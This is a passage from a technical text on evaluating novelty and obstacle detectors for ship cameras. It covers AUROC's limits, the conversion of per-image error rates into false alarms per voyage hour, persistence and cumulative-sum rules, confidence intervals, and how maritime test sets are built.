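Some tests use outliers more like the objects a ship meets. Ward, Borden and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying novel vessel classes with OOD methods*, used synthetic overhead images to test how a vessel classifier handles rare classes of ship. The software company Kitware (2024) applied the idea to camera images from Singapore. It trained a detector on eight kinds of object, excluding buoys, then tested whether the system would report buoys as novel. Withholding a class gives realistic novel objects with reliable labels, but the result depends on which class the testers withhold.

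In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) tested novelty scores on satellite radar images of cargo ships, fishing vessels and tankers from two datasets, withholding each class in turn. One score was the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average. The table gives the AUROC of this score for the best of six pretrained models.

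| Withheld class | FUSARShip (about 1.5 m resolution) | OpenSARShip (about 20 m resolution) |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship | 59.6% | 57.9% |
| Fishing vessel | 66.3% | 82.9% |
| Tanker | 87.9% | 48.0% |

Tankers were the easiest class to recognise as novel in one dataset, but in the other they were recognised no better than chance. These figures overstate the method's performance, since the best model differs from test to test and nobody could have known in advance which to use. Softmax confidence did worse in several cases. Its best AUROC with fishing vessels withheld from FUSARShip was 42%, so the classifier tended to be more confident about the unknown ships than the known ones. Accuracy on the known classes didn't predict the novelty score either, as FUSARShip's highest novelty score came in the test where the classifier was worst at telling the remaining two classes apart. The images are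 from satellites, so the percentages don't apply to a ship's camera, but a camera benchmark with one withheld class has the same weakness.

A high average score can hide poor performance on individual objects. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) describes a system that recognises ships by small peculiarities in their identification radio signals and rejects transmitters it has not enrolled. Ten or more days after enrolment, its AUROC was 95.6% with every vessel weighted equally and 94.0% with every trial weighted equally, but four of the 31 unknown vessels had individual scores below 90%. The problem is worse in a camera benchmark that pools images, because one easy object filmed for ten minutes can outweigh several hard ones filmed briefly.

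Researchers who create anomalies for a test also choose how large they are. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) tested detection on vessel data with added noise, and detection was weaker when the noise was smaller. A tester can therefore raise the AUROC by adding more noise.

### Time

If a test includes 120 images of a container taken as a ferry approaches it, the AUROC doesn't depend on their order. The order matters in practice, though, because a monitor that gives the container a high score at 500 metres is far more useful than one that does so only at 50 metres.

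A detector with a high AUROC can still be slow to raise an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for faults in simulated control tasks, compared eight detectors on a simulated moon lander flown by a trained neural network. It tested nine kinds of fault, with 20 runs for each, and the fault began a third of the way through the run. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 87.4%, predicts the lander's next state and scores the error. After the fault began, it took an average of 272 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm. A detector based on statistics over a short window had an AUROC of 83.9% and took 49 steps.

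Part of the delay comes from the threshold rather than the score. Mittag and colleagues set the slow detector's threshold at the highest score it had produced on held-out fault-free runs, whereas most of the others used a high percentile. A lower threshold would have brought earlier alarms but also more false ones, and the AUROC reflects neither effect.

The benchmark is weaker evidence that choosing a detector by AUROC is a mistake when false positives matter. For eight of the nine faults, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest FPR95. The exception was a fault that disturbed the lander only when its main engine fired. The detector with the best AUROC for that fault, at 63.6%, had an FPR95 of 87.6%. Another detector had a lower FPR95 of 76.4%, but its AUROC was below 50%, and neither was good enough to use.

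AUROC can be inflated when a detector's scores drift over time. One detector had an average AUROC of 90.1% when the researchers compared its scores after a fault with its scores before it. When they instead compared the post-fault scores with scores from fault-free runs at the same time steps, the average fell to 53.9%. The detector's score tended to rise late in a run with or without a fault. A ship monitor's AUROC could be inflated in the same way if the novel test images came from the evening and the ordinary ones from midday.

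### Thirty thousand false alarms an hour

Published AUROCs rarely come with a rate that operators would recognise, such as false alarms per hour. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) reports this rate for security cameras. The audit covered four datasets of pedestrian and campus scenes and four off-the-shelf image encoders. The detector compared each image with the five most similar images of normal activity, much as the harbour monitor compares descriptions. The median was 31,931 false alarms an hour at ten images a second, with thresholds that caught 90% of the anomalous images.

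The figure of 31,931 counts flagged images, not alarms. An hour at ten images a second contains 36,000 images, so the detector was flagging about 89% of the ordinary ones. The 5-second merging rule would join flags that dense into an almost continuous alarm, and the hourly count might be close to one. That alarm would be as useless to the crew as 31,931 separate ones.

Of the 64 evaluations behind the median, 48 also tested the detector on a different dataset from the one that supplied its normal images. Their average AUROC was 49.9%, and random scores would have produced about 32,400 false alarms an hour. The overall median therefore mainly describes a detector working in a different place from the one it had learned. When the normal and test images came from the same dataset, the average AUROC was 70.4% and the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, which is still about seven a second.

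Rashidi chose a deliberately simple detector, so the audit doesn't show how a monitor built for ships would perform, or what error rate goes with an AUROC of 95%. But the detector's performance collapsed when the location changed, so a monitor that works well in its home harbour could behave quite differently along the coast. DINOv2, the encoder with the best average in familiar scenes, had the worst average in unfamiliar ones.

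### The case for AUROC, and two proposed replacements

AUROC is still useful despite these criticisms. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a team can compare a detector that produces energy scores such as −12 with one that produces cosine distances such as 0.31, without converting the scores or choosing a threshold for each. It also doesn't depend on the proportion of novel images in the test, which makes results from tests of different sizes easier to compare. Such comparisons can still mislead. In the surveillance audit, the datasets with more anomalous images had higher AUROCs, probably because their anomalies were easier to see. Because AUROC uses every pair of novel and ordinary images, it is steadier than the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, which may depend on a handful of ordinary images with unusually high scores. It works well for choosing among early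 designs or noticing that an update has broken something.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a different summary, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). They plot the false-positive rate and the miss rate against the threshold, from 0 to 1, and average the areas under the two curves. A lower AUTC is better. It is meant to favor monitors whose ordinary and novel scores lie far apart, because a small mistake in setting the threshold then does little harm. AUROC does not measure this advantage, since two monitors can both reach 100% when one leaves a wide gap between the groups and the other almost none.

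However, AUTC can also rank a useless monitor above a better one, because it depends only on the average ordinary score and the average novel score. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the false-positive curve equals the average ordinary score, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average novel score. AUTC is the mean of these two areas, so lower is better. Suppose monitor A from the earlier example scores ordinary images at 0.20, the 90 easy novel images at 0.90 and the ten hard ones at 0.10. Its AUTC is (0.20 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.19. If monitor B, the useless one, scores glint at 0.95, other ordinary images at 0.05 and novel images at 0.90, its AUTC is (0.14 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.12, which again ranks it above A. AUTC also changes when someone rescales the scores, even if the ranking of the images stays the same, and an energy score needs rescaling before AUTC can be used.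 The paper that introduced AUTC acknowledges this sensitivity to rescaling and advises reporting both error rates at a fixed threshold alongside it.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that most papers define a monitor's purpose as catching a classifier's mistakes, but then test whether it can recognise outliers. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the classifier's error rate on the images that the monitor accepts, averaged over all thresholds. If the monitor accepts 95 images at one threshold and the classifier gets two of them wrong, the risk there is 2.1%. AURC suits a team that defines the monitor's task as catching model errors, but it has the same drawbacks as that definition. It also averages over thresholds that would reject half of all images, which no ship would use.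 Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that a single working point may sometimes be more appropriate.

For a ship, the most informative benchmark figure is the share of novel objects flagged, listed by kind of object, at a threshold that flags a stated, very small share of ordinary images. Few maritime tests are large enough to provide it. The SHIPS test set has roughly 3,000 images, so a single wrongly flagged image already means a false-positive rate of about 1 in 3,000. To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 from about ten wrongly flagged images, a team needs 100,000 ordinary images, or about 28 hours of footage at one image a second.

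## From errors per image to false alarms per voyage hour

Benchmarks report errors per image, but a crew has to live with errors per hour. The simplest conversion multiplies two numbers:

flagged images per hour = images per hour × false-positive rate

The result counts flagged images, which can differ greatly from the number of alarms the crew hears. It is still a useful first check because it can rule out a threshold before anyone goes to sea.

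### Two conversions

Christensen and colleagues tested their harbour monitor on 100 ordinary images and on ten they edited to show hazards such as a burning dock, sheets of ice and floating containers. The monitor flagged all ten edited images and about 4% of the ordinary ones. It needs one to two seconds per image, including a call to a model in the cloud, so it scores 1,800 to 3,600 images an hour. At a false-positive rate of 4%, it would flag 72 to 144 ordinary images an hour.

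Most of these flags result from the threshold, which the researchers set so that about 5% of the stored images exceed it. Images similar to these would produce 90 to 180 flags an hour, however well the monitor recognises novel objects. The test is also too small to estimate the rate precisely. Four flagged images in 100 are compatible with a true rate from 1.1% to 9.9% (a 95% confidence interval), or about 40 to 360 flags an hour at one image a second. Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true-positive rate as low as 74%.

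The 1,000 stored images and the 100 test images came from an existing collection, ABOSHIP PLUS, not from the vessel's own voyages. Rashidi found that a detector can do much worse in an unfamiliar place, so the rate in the harbour could be quite different.

The second example is WaSR, a network that labels every part of a boat's camera image as water, sky or obstacle. It detects obstacles of all kinds, not just novel ones, but a novelty monitor has to cope with the same glint and foam. On the MODS benchmark, Bovcon and colleagues reported 2.6 false detections by WaSR per 100 images, and 0.7 per 100 within the 15-metre danger zone. Their camera took ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the formula gives 936 false detections an hour, including 252 in the danger zone.

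Even these figures may be ten times too low. Bovcon and colleagues annotated only every tenth of their 80,828 images, so they could check detections in only about 8,080. WaSR's 56.8 correct detections per 100 images, at a recall of 87.5%, imply about 65 obstacles per 100 images. But the benchmark has 63,579 annotated obstacles, or nearly eight per annotated image. The researchers most likely divided their detection counts by the total number of images, including those they had not annotated. If so, WaSR made about 26 false detections per 100 annotated images, and would produce 936 an hour at one image a second and over 9,000 at ten images a second.

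The number of false alarms per hour depends on the image rate as much as the error rate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) applies the same conversion to detectors of attacks on industrial plants. A detector that decides once every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and 1% produces about 29. The harbour monitor's 4% would produce 115 flags a day at that rate, but 3,456 at one image a second. Blakely treats such a figure as an upper limit on the alarm rate rather than a count of alarms, partly because some detectors produce only one score for every 20 that others produce.

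### Why flagged images are not alarms

A patch of sun glint that triggers a flag in one image will often trigger another in the next. The harbour monitor's 144 flagged images in an hour could come from 144 separate glints, 25 seconds apart, or from one patch that lasts 2 minutes and 24 seconds. The multiplication gives the same answer for both cases, but under the 5-second merging rule, the crew would hear 144 alarms in the first and one in the second.

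Flickering scores cause the opposite problem. A detector that switches between normal and abnormal on consecutive frames can have a high AUROC and still produce many false alarms, according to *From Frames to Events* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate security-camera detectors.

Benchmark footage also differs from an ordinary voyage. Bovcon and colleagues recorded about 48 hours on eight voyages, then kept 94 sequences totalling about two and a quarter hours. They chose these partly because they contained things that make detection harder, including strong glitter, foam, shellfish farms and floating debris. WaSR probably makes fewer errors per hour on the other 46 hours, but measuring the difference would require running it on them. The harbour monitor's test may instead understate its errors, because the test images came from the same collection as the monitor's stored images.

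### Waiting for several flagged images

Designers often suppress brief false flags with a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only when the monitor has flagged at least k of the last n images. If the monitor flags each ordinary image independently with probability p, the chance that it flags exactly i of n images is C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. Summing this chance over i from k to n gives the share of time that the rule is satisfied. For three of five images and p = 4%, the share is 0.06%.

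Each alarm can last for several images, so the number of alarms is smaller than the number of images at which the rule is satisfied. A new alarm starts when the monitor flags the newest image, has flagged exactly k − 1 of the n − 1 images before it, and did not flag the image that has just dropped out of the window. The probability of this is

alarm starts per image = C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k + 1)

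Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 4% of images, with errors independent from one image to the next, and raises an alarm when at least three of the last five images are flagged. The probability that a new false alarm starts at any given image is then 6 × 0.04³ × 0.96³, or 0.00034. At one image a second, this rule reduces 144 wrongly flagged images an hour to about 1.2 false alarms.

This reduction depends on images being flagged independently of each other. The table shows what happens if glint instead produces runs of flagged images, where the overall share stays at 4% and a run has the same probability of ending at each image.

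| Average length of a run | Flagged images per hour | Runs per hour | Alarms per hour, three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 image (independent) | 144 | 138 | 1.2 |
| 5 images | 144 | 29 | 18 |
| 30 images | 144 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

With runs of five images, the rule lets through 15 times as many alarms as the calculation for independent images predicts. With runs of 30, there are fewer alarms only because there are fewer runs, and the rule removes hardly any alarms. All three monitors have the same false-positive rate, so they could not be distinguished by testing them on separate still images.

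Results from other fields also suggest that extra frames add limited new information. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for 3D object detection in driving. Extending its window from one frame to eight reduced its false alarm rate only from 82.6% to 77.4%, at a true-positive rate of 95%. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, report a much larger drop in the false alarm rate for fire and smoke, from 52% to 4%. But they combined confirmation over several frames with other filters, so confirmation may account for only part of the drop.

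A network can use successive images more effectively if it learns how things move. In *Temporal Context for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*, Žust and Kristan (2022) gave WaSR the five previous images along with the current one. Reflections and glitter ripple with the water while solid objects keep their shape, and the new network learned to use this difference. On MODS, its false detections fell from 2,492 to 1,540 overall and from 629 to 261 in the danger zone, while correct detections hardly changed. Averaging the network's internal features over the six images gave a smaller reduction, to 1,771 overall and 474 in the danger zone. The network still mistook reflections for objects on very still water, where there are no ripples. A persistence rule would have trouble there too, because such reflections stay in place from one image to the next.

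Persistence rules also delay correct alarms. The delay is two seconds in the invented ferry log. When the harbour monitor scores only one image every two seconds, waiting for three flagged images adds at least four seconds. The delay grows if waves hide the container in some images. Suppose the monitor flags each image of the container with a probability of 50%, again independently. On average, the first flag comes after two images, but the three-of-five rule takes 7.3 images and a three-in-a-row rule takes 14. At 12 knots, the ship loses about 33 metres of warning distance with the three-of-five rule and 74 metres with the three-in-a-row rule, compared with a single flag. A team that reports a lower false alarm rate from a persistence rule should therefore also report the added delay.

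A cooldown, which blocks repeat alarms for a set time, also lowers the count. Dumitru and Spînu apply theirs separately to each camera, type of event and subject, so a second unknown person still raises an alarm. A ship's cooldown needs a similar distinction. If it blocks every alarm from the forward camera for five minutes, a false alarm from a patch of glint can block the alarm for a container that appears three minutes later.

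### Keeping a running total

A persistence rule gives a score just above the threshold the same weight as one far above it. A cumulative-sum detector also takes the size of the score into account. Doshi and Yilmaz (2020), in *Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos with Asymptotic Bounds*, built one for security cameras. For each image, they measure how far its most unusual object lies from stored examples of normal footage. They then subtract a baseline, such as the level that 95% of normal examples stay below. The difference, δ, is usually negative for ordinary images and positive for unusual ones. The detector adds it to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

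new total = max(old total + δ, 0)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a limit h. Ordinary images keep the total near zero, while an object that stays in view pushes it up. A very unusual object pushes the total past the limit quickly, and a faint one can still do so after enough images.

The method comes with a formula for the mean time between false alarms, which is at least e^(ωh) images. Here ω is the positive number for which e^(ωδ) averages exactly 1 over ordinary images. In a simplified version, each flagged image adds 1 to the total and each unflagged image subtracts 1. If the monitor flags 4% of ordinary images, ω has to satisfy

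0.04 × e^ω + 0.96 × e^(−ω) = 1

The solution is e^ω = 24. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 3, the mean time between false alarms is at least 24³ = 13,824 images, or 3.8 hours at one image a second. Raising the limit to 4 multiplies this lower bound by 24, to 92 hours. It also delays a correct alarm by one image if the monitor flags every image of the object.

However, the proof assumes that ordinary scores are independent over time. If flagged images come in runs of five on average, about half of the 29 runs an hour last at least four images, and each of these raises the total from 0 to 4. The crew would hear about 15 false alarms an hour instead of one every 92 hours. Doshi and Yilmaz consider independence a safe assumption when nothing abnormal is in view, and the false alarms they measured on three sets of pedestrian and campus footage were consistent with the formula. A ship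 steaming towards a low sun is a harder case because the glint stays in view while the ship holds its course. The team can use the formula to choose a starting value for the limit, but still has to measure the alarm rate on footage from the ship.

### Replaying whole voyages

The direct way to measure the rate is to run the monitor on continuous recordings of ordinary voyages, decide what caused each alarm, and divide the number of false alarms by the hours monitored. This method counts merged alarms, so the team does not need to assume how flagged images cluster.

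The team must choose voyages by a rule that ignores what happened on them, such as taking every departure on certain dates, and use each recording from berth to berth. Leaving out a dull crossing makes the false alarm rate too high, and leaving out one with bad glare makes it too low. Time when the monitor was not working, such as when salt covered the lens, does not count as monitored hours, but the team should report how long it lasted.

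The replay must use the same image rate, threshold and merging rule as the ship's computer will, and it must process the images in order, without access to later ones. Doshi and Yilmaz note that several published methods rescale each video's scores by that video's lowest and highest scores. This works on a recording, but a voyage's lowest and highest scores aren't available until the voyage is over.

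The review takes little time, because 12 alarms in 72 hours leave only 12 short clips to judge.

*Automatic Round-the-Clock Detection of Whales for Mitigation from Underwater Noise Impacts* (Zitterbart, Kindermann and colleagues, 2013) reports this kind of count at sea for a detector with a known target. The researchers mounted a rotating thermal camera 28.5 metres above the water on the research ship *Polarstern*. Their software searched the images for whale blows, the warm clouds of breath that whales exhale at the surface. It produced about six false alerts an hour, many of them caused by birds near the ship. On an independent set of recordings, the part of the software that separates blows from other warm shapes had an AUROC of 98% at night and 90% by day. The system therefore produced a false alert about every ten minutes even though this part had a high AUROC. That rate was acceptable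 on the *Polarstern*, where the system worked as a "bell-ringer" for an observer who checked each clip, but an operator supervising several ships might not accept it.

### How many hours are enough

If false alarms occur independently at a constant average rate, their number in a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly x alarms when the average is m is e^(−m) × m^x / x!. A team can use this formula to find which averages are compatible with the number of alarms it counted.

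Suppose the replay produces 12 false alarms in 72 monitored hours, or four per 24 hours. The 95% interval for the average number in 72 hours runs from 6.2 to 21.0. If the average were 6.2, the chance of 12 or more alarms would be 2.5%, and if it were 21.0, the chance of 12 or fewer would also be 2.5%. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about two to seven per 24 monitored hours.

If m is the expected number of false alarms in a trial, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), which drops to 5% when m is 3.0. If the true rate were one a day or more, a team would have at most a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 72 hours. A 72-hour trial without a false alarm therefore supports a rate below one a day at 95% confidence. To support a rate below one a week, the team would need 504 hours without a false alarm.

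Seeing a few alarms does not end the test, but the team then needs more footage to support the same claim.

| False alarms seen | Hours needed to support fewer than one a day at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72 |
| 1 | 114 |
| 2 | 151 |
| 5 | 252 |

The team has to fix the number of hours beforehand. If it restarts the count after every false alarm, even a monitor that averages one false alarm a day will eventually run for 72 hours without one.

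### When alarms come in clusters

The Poisson interval is too narrow when one cause produces many alarms, as happened on the *Polarstern*. Zitterbart and colleagues divided the record of a 31-day expedition into two-hour watches and found no false alerts in 45% of them. If the alerts had been independent, with a constant rate, that percentage would imply an average of 0.8 per watch, and even ten in one watch would be extremely rare. But at times, when flocks of birds or floating blocks of ice surrounded the ship, there was more than one false alert a minute.

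A team can allow for clustering with a bootstrap that resamples whole voyages. Suppose the 72 hours consist of 20 voyages of equal length, and that ten of the 12 false alarms occurred on one voyage into a low sun, two other voyages had one each, and 17 had none. A computer draws 20 voyages at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the false alarm rate for this set and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these rates.

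In this example, the interval runs from 0 to 11 false alarms a day, compared with 2 to 7 under the Poisson assumption. The estimate is still 4 a day, but it depends almost entirely on how often the ship sails into a low sun, and the team has seen that happen on only one voyage.

The team should resample whatever unit would differ if it repeated the study. Blakely resampled types of simulated attack, reasoning that a repeat of the study would have drawn different attacks. Rashidi calculated intervals for AUROC by resampling single frames. This treats neighbouring frames as separate evidence and makes the intervals too narrow. Even whole voyages can be too small a unit. If a ferry makes 20 crossings in one day, they cover only one day's weather, so the team should resample days.

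Resampling fails when there are no alarms, because every new set also has none and the interval shrinks to zero. The team can then use the 72-hour rule, but clustering weakens that rule too. Counting voyages instead of hours is more cautious. If none of 20 voyages had a false alarm, the share of voyages with at least one is below 14% at 95% confidence, provided the voyages are independent.

### Matching the recordings to the route

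An average over the recorded hours describes the ship's future service only if the conditions are similar. Recordings made in one calm month may contain little glare and few sailing boats, and both can cause false alarms. The team can correct for this by calculating a rate for each set of conditions and weighting it by the share of time that the ship will spend in them:

expected rate = sum of (share of route time × false alarms / hours recorded)

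The table divides the same 12 alarms among three sets of conditions.

| Conditions | Hours recorded | False alarms | Alarms per hour | Share of time on the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm sea, no low sun | 54 | 1 | 0.02 | 60% |
| Low sun ahead | 6 | 10 | 1.67 | 20% |
| Rough sea, no low sun | 12 | 1 | 0.08 | 20% |
| Total | 72 | 12 | 0.17 | 100% |

The weighted rate is 0.36 false alarms an hour, or 8.7 a day, more than twice the unweighted rate of four a day. Low sun made up only 8% of the recordings but will make up 20% of the route. It accounts for over 90% of the weighted rate, based on six hours of recordings. The most useful next step would be to record more voyages into a low sun, because another 50 calm hours would hardly change the estimate. Repeating the weighting for each resampled set of voyages gives an interval for the weighted rate.

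Sea state, light and traffic are the obvious conditions to weight, but the team can't divide its footage too finely. Three levels of each make 27 combinations, so a 72-hour sample would average less than three hours per combination. It is better to start with the few conditions that cause most of the alarms. Light is probably one of them, since AUROC on the *Polarstern* dropped in the daytime, which Zitterbart and colleagues attribute to glare. Traffic matters because an alarm on a known boat counts as false, so a summer weekend can produce more false alarms than a weekday in November.

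Weighting cannot make up for conditions that nobody recorded. On the 31-day *Polarstern* expedition, visibility was below 500 metres only 0.5% of the time, and winds above force 7 lasted less than 12 hours. An average from that expedition would be a poor guide to a foggy route. If the ship will meet fog and the recordings contain none, the team should list fog as untested and leave it out of the average.

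### Working back from one alarm a day

The conversion also works in reverse, giving the false-positive rate required for an acceptable alarm rate. A monitor that scores one image a second scores 86,400 images in 24 hours. If every flagged image became an alarm, a limit of one false alarm a day would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 86,400, or 0.0012%. The harbour monitor's 4% rate is roughly 3,500 times higher.

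A test with 100 ordinary images cannot check such a rate. One flagged image gives a measured rate of 1%, or 864 flags a day. If the monitor flags none of the 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, or more than 2,500 flags a day. The 1,000 stored images are also too few for setting the threshold. Even if the researchers set it at the highest of the 1,000 scores, they should expect about one new ordinary image in 1,000 to exceed it, or 86 a day.

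To support a false-alarm rate of 1 in 86,400 images, the monitor must score about 259,000 independent ordinary images without flagging any. Recording that many at one image a second takes 72 hours, the same as under the zero-alarm rule, but consecutive images are not independent.

Merging each run of flagged images into one alarm makes the requirement less severe. If the runs are 30 images long, the monitor can flag one ordinary image in 2,880 and still average one false alarm a day. But the length of the runs depends on the water, the light and the monitor, and the team can measure it only on continuous footage.

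## Building a test set from recorded, edited and simulated images

A team can measure the false alarm rate on footage from ordinary voyages, but this footage contains too few novel objects to measure the miss rate. To get more, the team can withhold a known class from training, reuse the objects that datasets label "other", search recordings and public video, edit objects into real images, or simulate whole scenes. The miss rate measured on images from any of these sources may be far from the rate at sea.

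### Withheld classes

The easiest way to get novel objects for a test set is to leave a class that the team has already labelled out of training. Kitware, for example, trained its detector without buoys and then treated buoys as novel. The team has to remove every training image that shows a buoy, because a model trained on unlabelled buoys learns to treat them as background. The team also has to keep buoys out of the ordinary images that the monitor uses for comparison, or the monitor will give buoys low novelty scores.

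Withheld classes are common objects, since a team needs many labelled images of a class to withhold it. People also paint buoys to be seen, while a lost container lies low in the water. A monitor may therefore do better on withheld buoys than on lost containers.

Withheld objects also tend to resemble the classes that remain. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects monitors that score the output of an object detector. When the unknown objects resembled a known class, such as zebras for a detector that knew horses, the monitors correctly identified about 14% of them. For the least similar objects, the figure was between 3% and 9%, depending on the type of monitor. The detectors missed most unknown objects, so the monitors had nothing to score. The results for the two groups came from detectors with different training data, so resemblance may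 not explain the whole difference. However, the detectors also mistook similar objects for a known class more often.

A team using this method should withhold each class in turn and report the worst result along with the average. It can also withhold finer classes, such as one type of buoy. The Computer Vision Foundation's list of papers from the *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision* (2026) includes IALA-10, a new benchmark for telling types of buoy apart.

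### The "other" objects in MODS

Some datasets have a catch-all class that seems to offer many unusual objects. In MODS, this class is called "other" and contains 56.7% of the 63,579 annotated objects, while vessels make up 42.6% and people 0.7%. Bovcon and colleagues recorded 48 hours of video for the dataset over seven months in two areas off the Slovenian coast. An expert steered the boat by hand and sometimes headed straight for an obstacle. The researchers kept 94 sequences and tested 600 paid online workers. The 101 who did well enough annotated the sequences, and experts corrected the results.

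Many of the "other" objects in MODS are not novel. MODS has only three labels, so this class includes every buoy and every swan. A team that wants novel objects has to look through the class and apply its own definition of novelty to each one.

The class still shows how much results depend on the kind of object. The table gives the share of objects found by two of the networks that Bovcon and colleagues tested.

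| | WaSR, whole image | WaSR, within 15 m | RefineNet, whole image | RefineNet, within 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels | 97% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| People | 91% | 88% | 91% | 94% |
| Other | 78% | 88% | 87% | 94% |

WaSR found 97% of vessels but only 78% of "other" objects, which account for about nine in ten of its misses. WaSR doesn't classify objects by type, so a missing class doesn't explain the gap. Size explains part of it, as WaSR found 73% of obstacles smaller than about 250 pixels and at least 96% in every larger size group. Within 15 metres, where objects look bigger, the gap shrinks from 19 percentage points to 9. RefineNet had a smaller gap but made nearly three times as many false detections as WaSR.

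An overall detection rate therefore depends on the mix of objects. If nine in ten objects in MODS were vessels and the rest were "other", WaSR would find about 95% of all objects, compared with the 87.5% that Bovcon and colleagues reported. The detection rate in a novelty test also depends on the mix, and the test needs known objects of the same apparent size as the novel ones for comparison. Without them, the team can't tell whether the monitor missed a container because it was novel or because it was small.

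### LaRS and its hard cases

*LaRS*, a newer dataset, covers more places. It contains 4,006 labelled images of lakes, rivers and seas, each with the nine images that preceded it. Žust, Perš and Kristan recorded about a third of the labelled images themselves and took 44% from existing datasets. They took the remaining 897 from public online videos, using search phrases such as "polar kayaking" and "night-time boat ride". Even so, 96% of the images show daylight.

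To find difficult images for LaRS, the researchers ran WaSR on the sequences and added images where it had missed an obstacle or mistaken a reflection for one. LaRS has eight classes of moving obstacle, and its "other" class contains 1,044 objects, or 5% of the total. Because buoys and animals have their own classes, the "other" objects in LaRS are better candidates for a novelty test than those in MODS.

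WaSR's F1 score was 91.4% on MODS but only 61.6% on LaRS. It beat DeepLabv3+, a general-purpose network, by 5.5 points on MODS but trailed it by 2.4 points on LaRS. The choice of images may have contributed to this reversal, because images that WaSR failed on lower its score more than other networks' scores. But LaRS also differs from MODS in that it includes rivers, has different training images, and requires a network to cover more of an obstacle for it to count as found.

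Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of objects, independently of each other. If a team builds a test set only from objects the first detector missed, the first will miss 100% of the set and the second will miss 20%, even though the detectors are equally good.

The bias goes the other way when the monitor is used to find the test objects. Suppose some footage contains 100 novel objects and the monitor flags 70 of them. If people review only the flagged images, the test set will contain only those 70 objects, and the monitor's measured miss rate will be 0% instead of 30%. The measured miss rate of a monitor with a similar design will also be too low. People should therefore search the footage without seeing the monitor's scores, using the video itself or another sensor such as radar.

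Both error rates are inflated when difficult images are more common in the test set than on the route. Suppose 10% of the novel objects on a route are hard to see, and the monitor misses 60% of these and 5% of the rest. Its miss rate is 10.5% on the route but 32.5% on a test set with equal numbers of hard and easy objects. Likewise, suppose the monitor wrongly flags 8% of ordinary images with strong glitter and 1% of the others. Its false-positive rate is 1.7% if a tenth of the ordinary images have strong glitter, as on the route, but 4.5% if half of them do, as in the test set. A team that sees the higher figure may raise the threshold unnecessarily and miss more objects.

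Hard cases are still worth collecting, because a random sample would contain very few of them. The team can correct the bias from this selection by weighting the results, as with voyages in different conditions, provided it recorded why it chose each image and knows how common such cases are on the route. It can estimate how common glitter is from ordinary footage, but it usually can't do the same for half-sunken containers, so it should report the hard and easy results separately there.

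### Public video and incident reports

Public video is a cheap way to add variety, but its camera height, lens and distances are usually unknown. A video of a drifting dock can show whether the monitor reacts to drifting docks at all, but not whether it would react to one 556 metres away. People also tend to film what they have already noticed, so faint objects are rare in such videos. Camera position is a problem in road research too. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) excluded one collection of road scenes from its survey partly because the cameras had a different height and viewpoint from those on the cars.

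Incident reports are more useful for choosing which objects to include in the test set than as a source of test images. A report that a ship struck a log is a good reason to include logs, but it may come without a usable image. The reports also leave out objects that ships passed safely, so they can't be used to estimate how often ships meet each kind of object.

### What the latest competitions measure

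The annual MaCVi workshop runs competitions on LaRS and other datasets. *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* reports that the winner of the obstacle track found 88.0% of obstacles with a precision of 81.6%. Its F1 score was 84.7%, up from 79.9% for the previous year's winner.

These scores are hard to relate to a ship's needs. The organisers point out that a network that marks the whole image as an obstacle finds every object and makes only one very large false detection. LaRS has about 5.2 moving obstacles per image, so if the test images are equally crowded, this useless network would have an F1 score of 2 × 5.2 / (2 × 5.2 + 1), or 91%, which is higher than the winner's. The competition therefore multiplies F1 by a measure of how many pixels the network classifies correctly.

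*4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from this year's LaRS track, in which networks had to outline each object and name its class. The score, panoptic quality, is the average overlap between predicted and true outlines multiplied by an F1 score for the objects found. The best of six teams scored 53.5, and a method the organisers ran outside the competition scored 57.3. The winning team scored 95.8 on water, sky and fixed obstacles but only 37.7 on the eight classes of moving obstacle. Detection was worst for the smallest objects, which were the most numerous.

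None of the five competitions in 2026 tested unknown objects, and none of the workshop's 15 paper titles mentions them. A team can use the workshop's scores to judge how well current networks find familiar obstacles, but it has to build its own novelty test.

### Known objects in the "unknown" set

Images used to test for unknown objects must not contain known ones. Montoya and colleagues checked a widely used benchmark that counts every detection in its "unknown" images as a mistake, on the assumption that none of them shows a known class. They found 106 images with people or parts of people and 142 with dining tables, although "person" and "dining table" were both known classes. If the detector correctly finds a person in such an image and the monitor accepts the detection, the benchmark wrongly records an error by the monitor.

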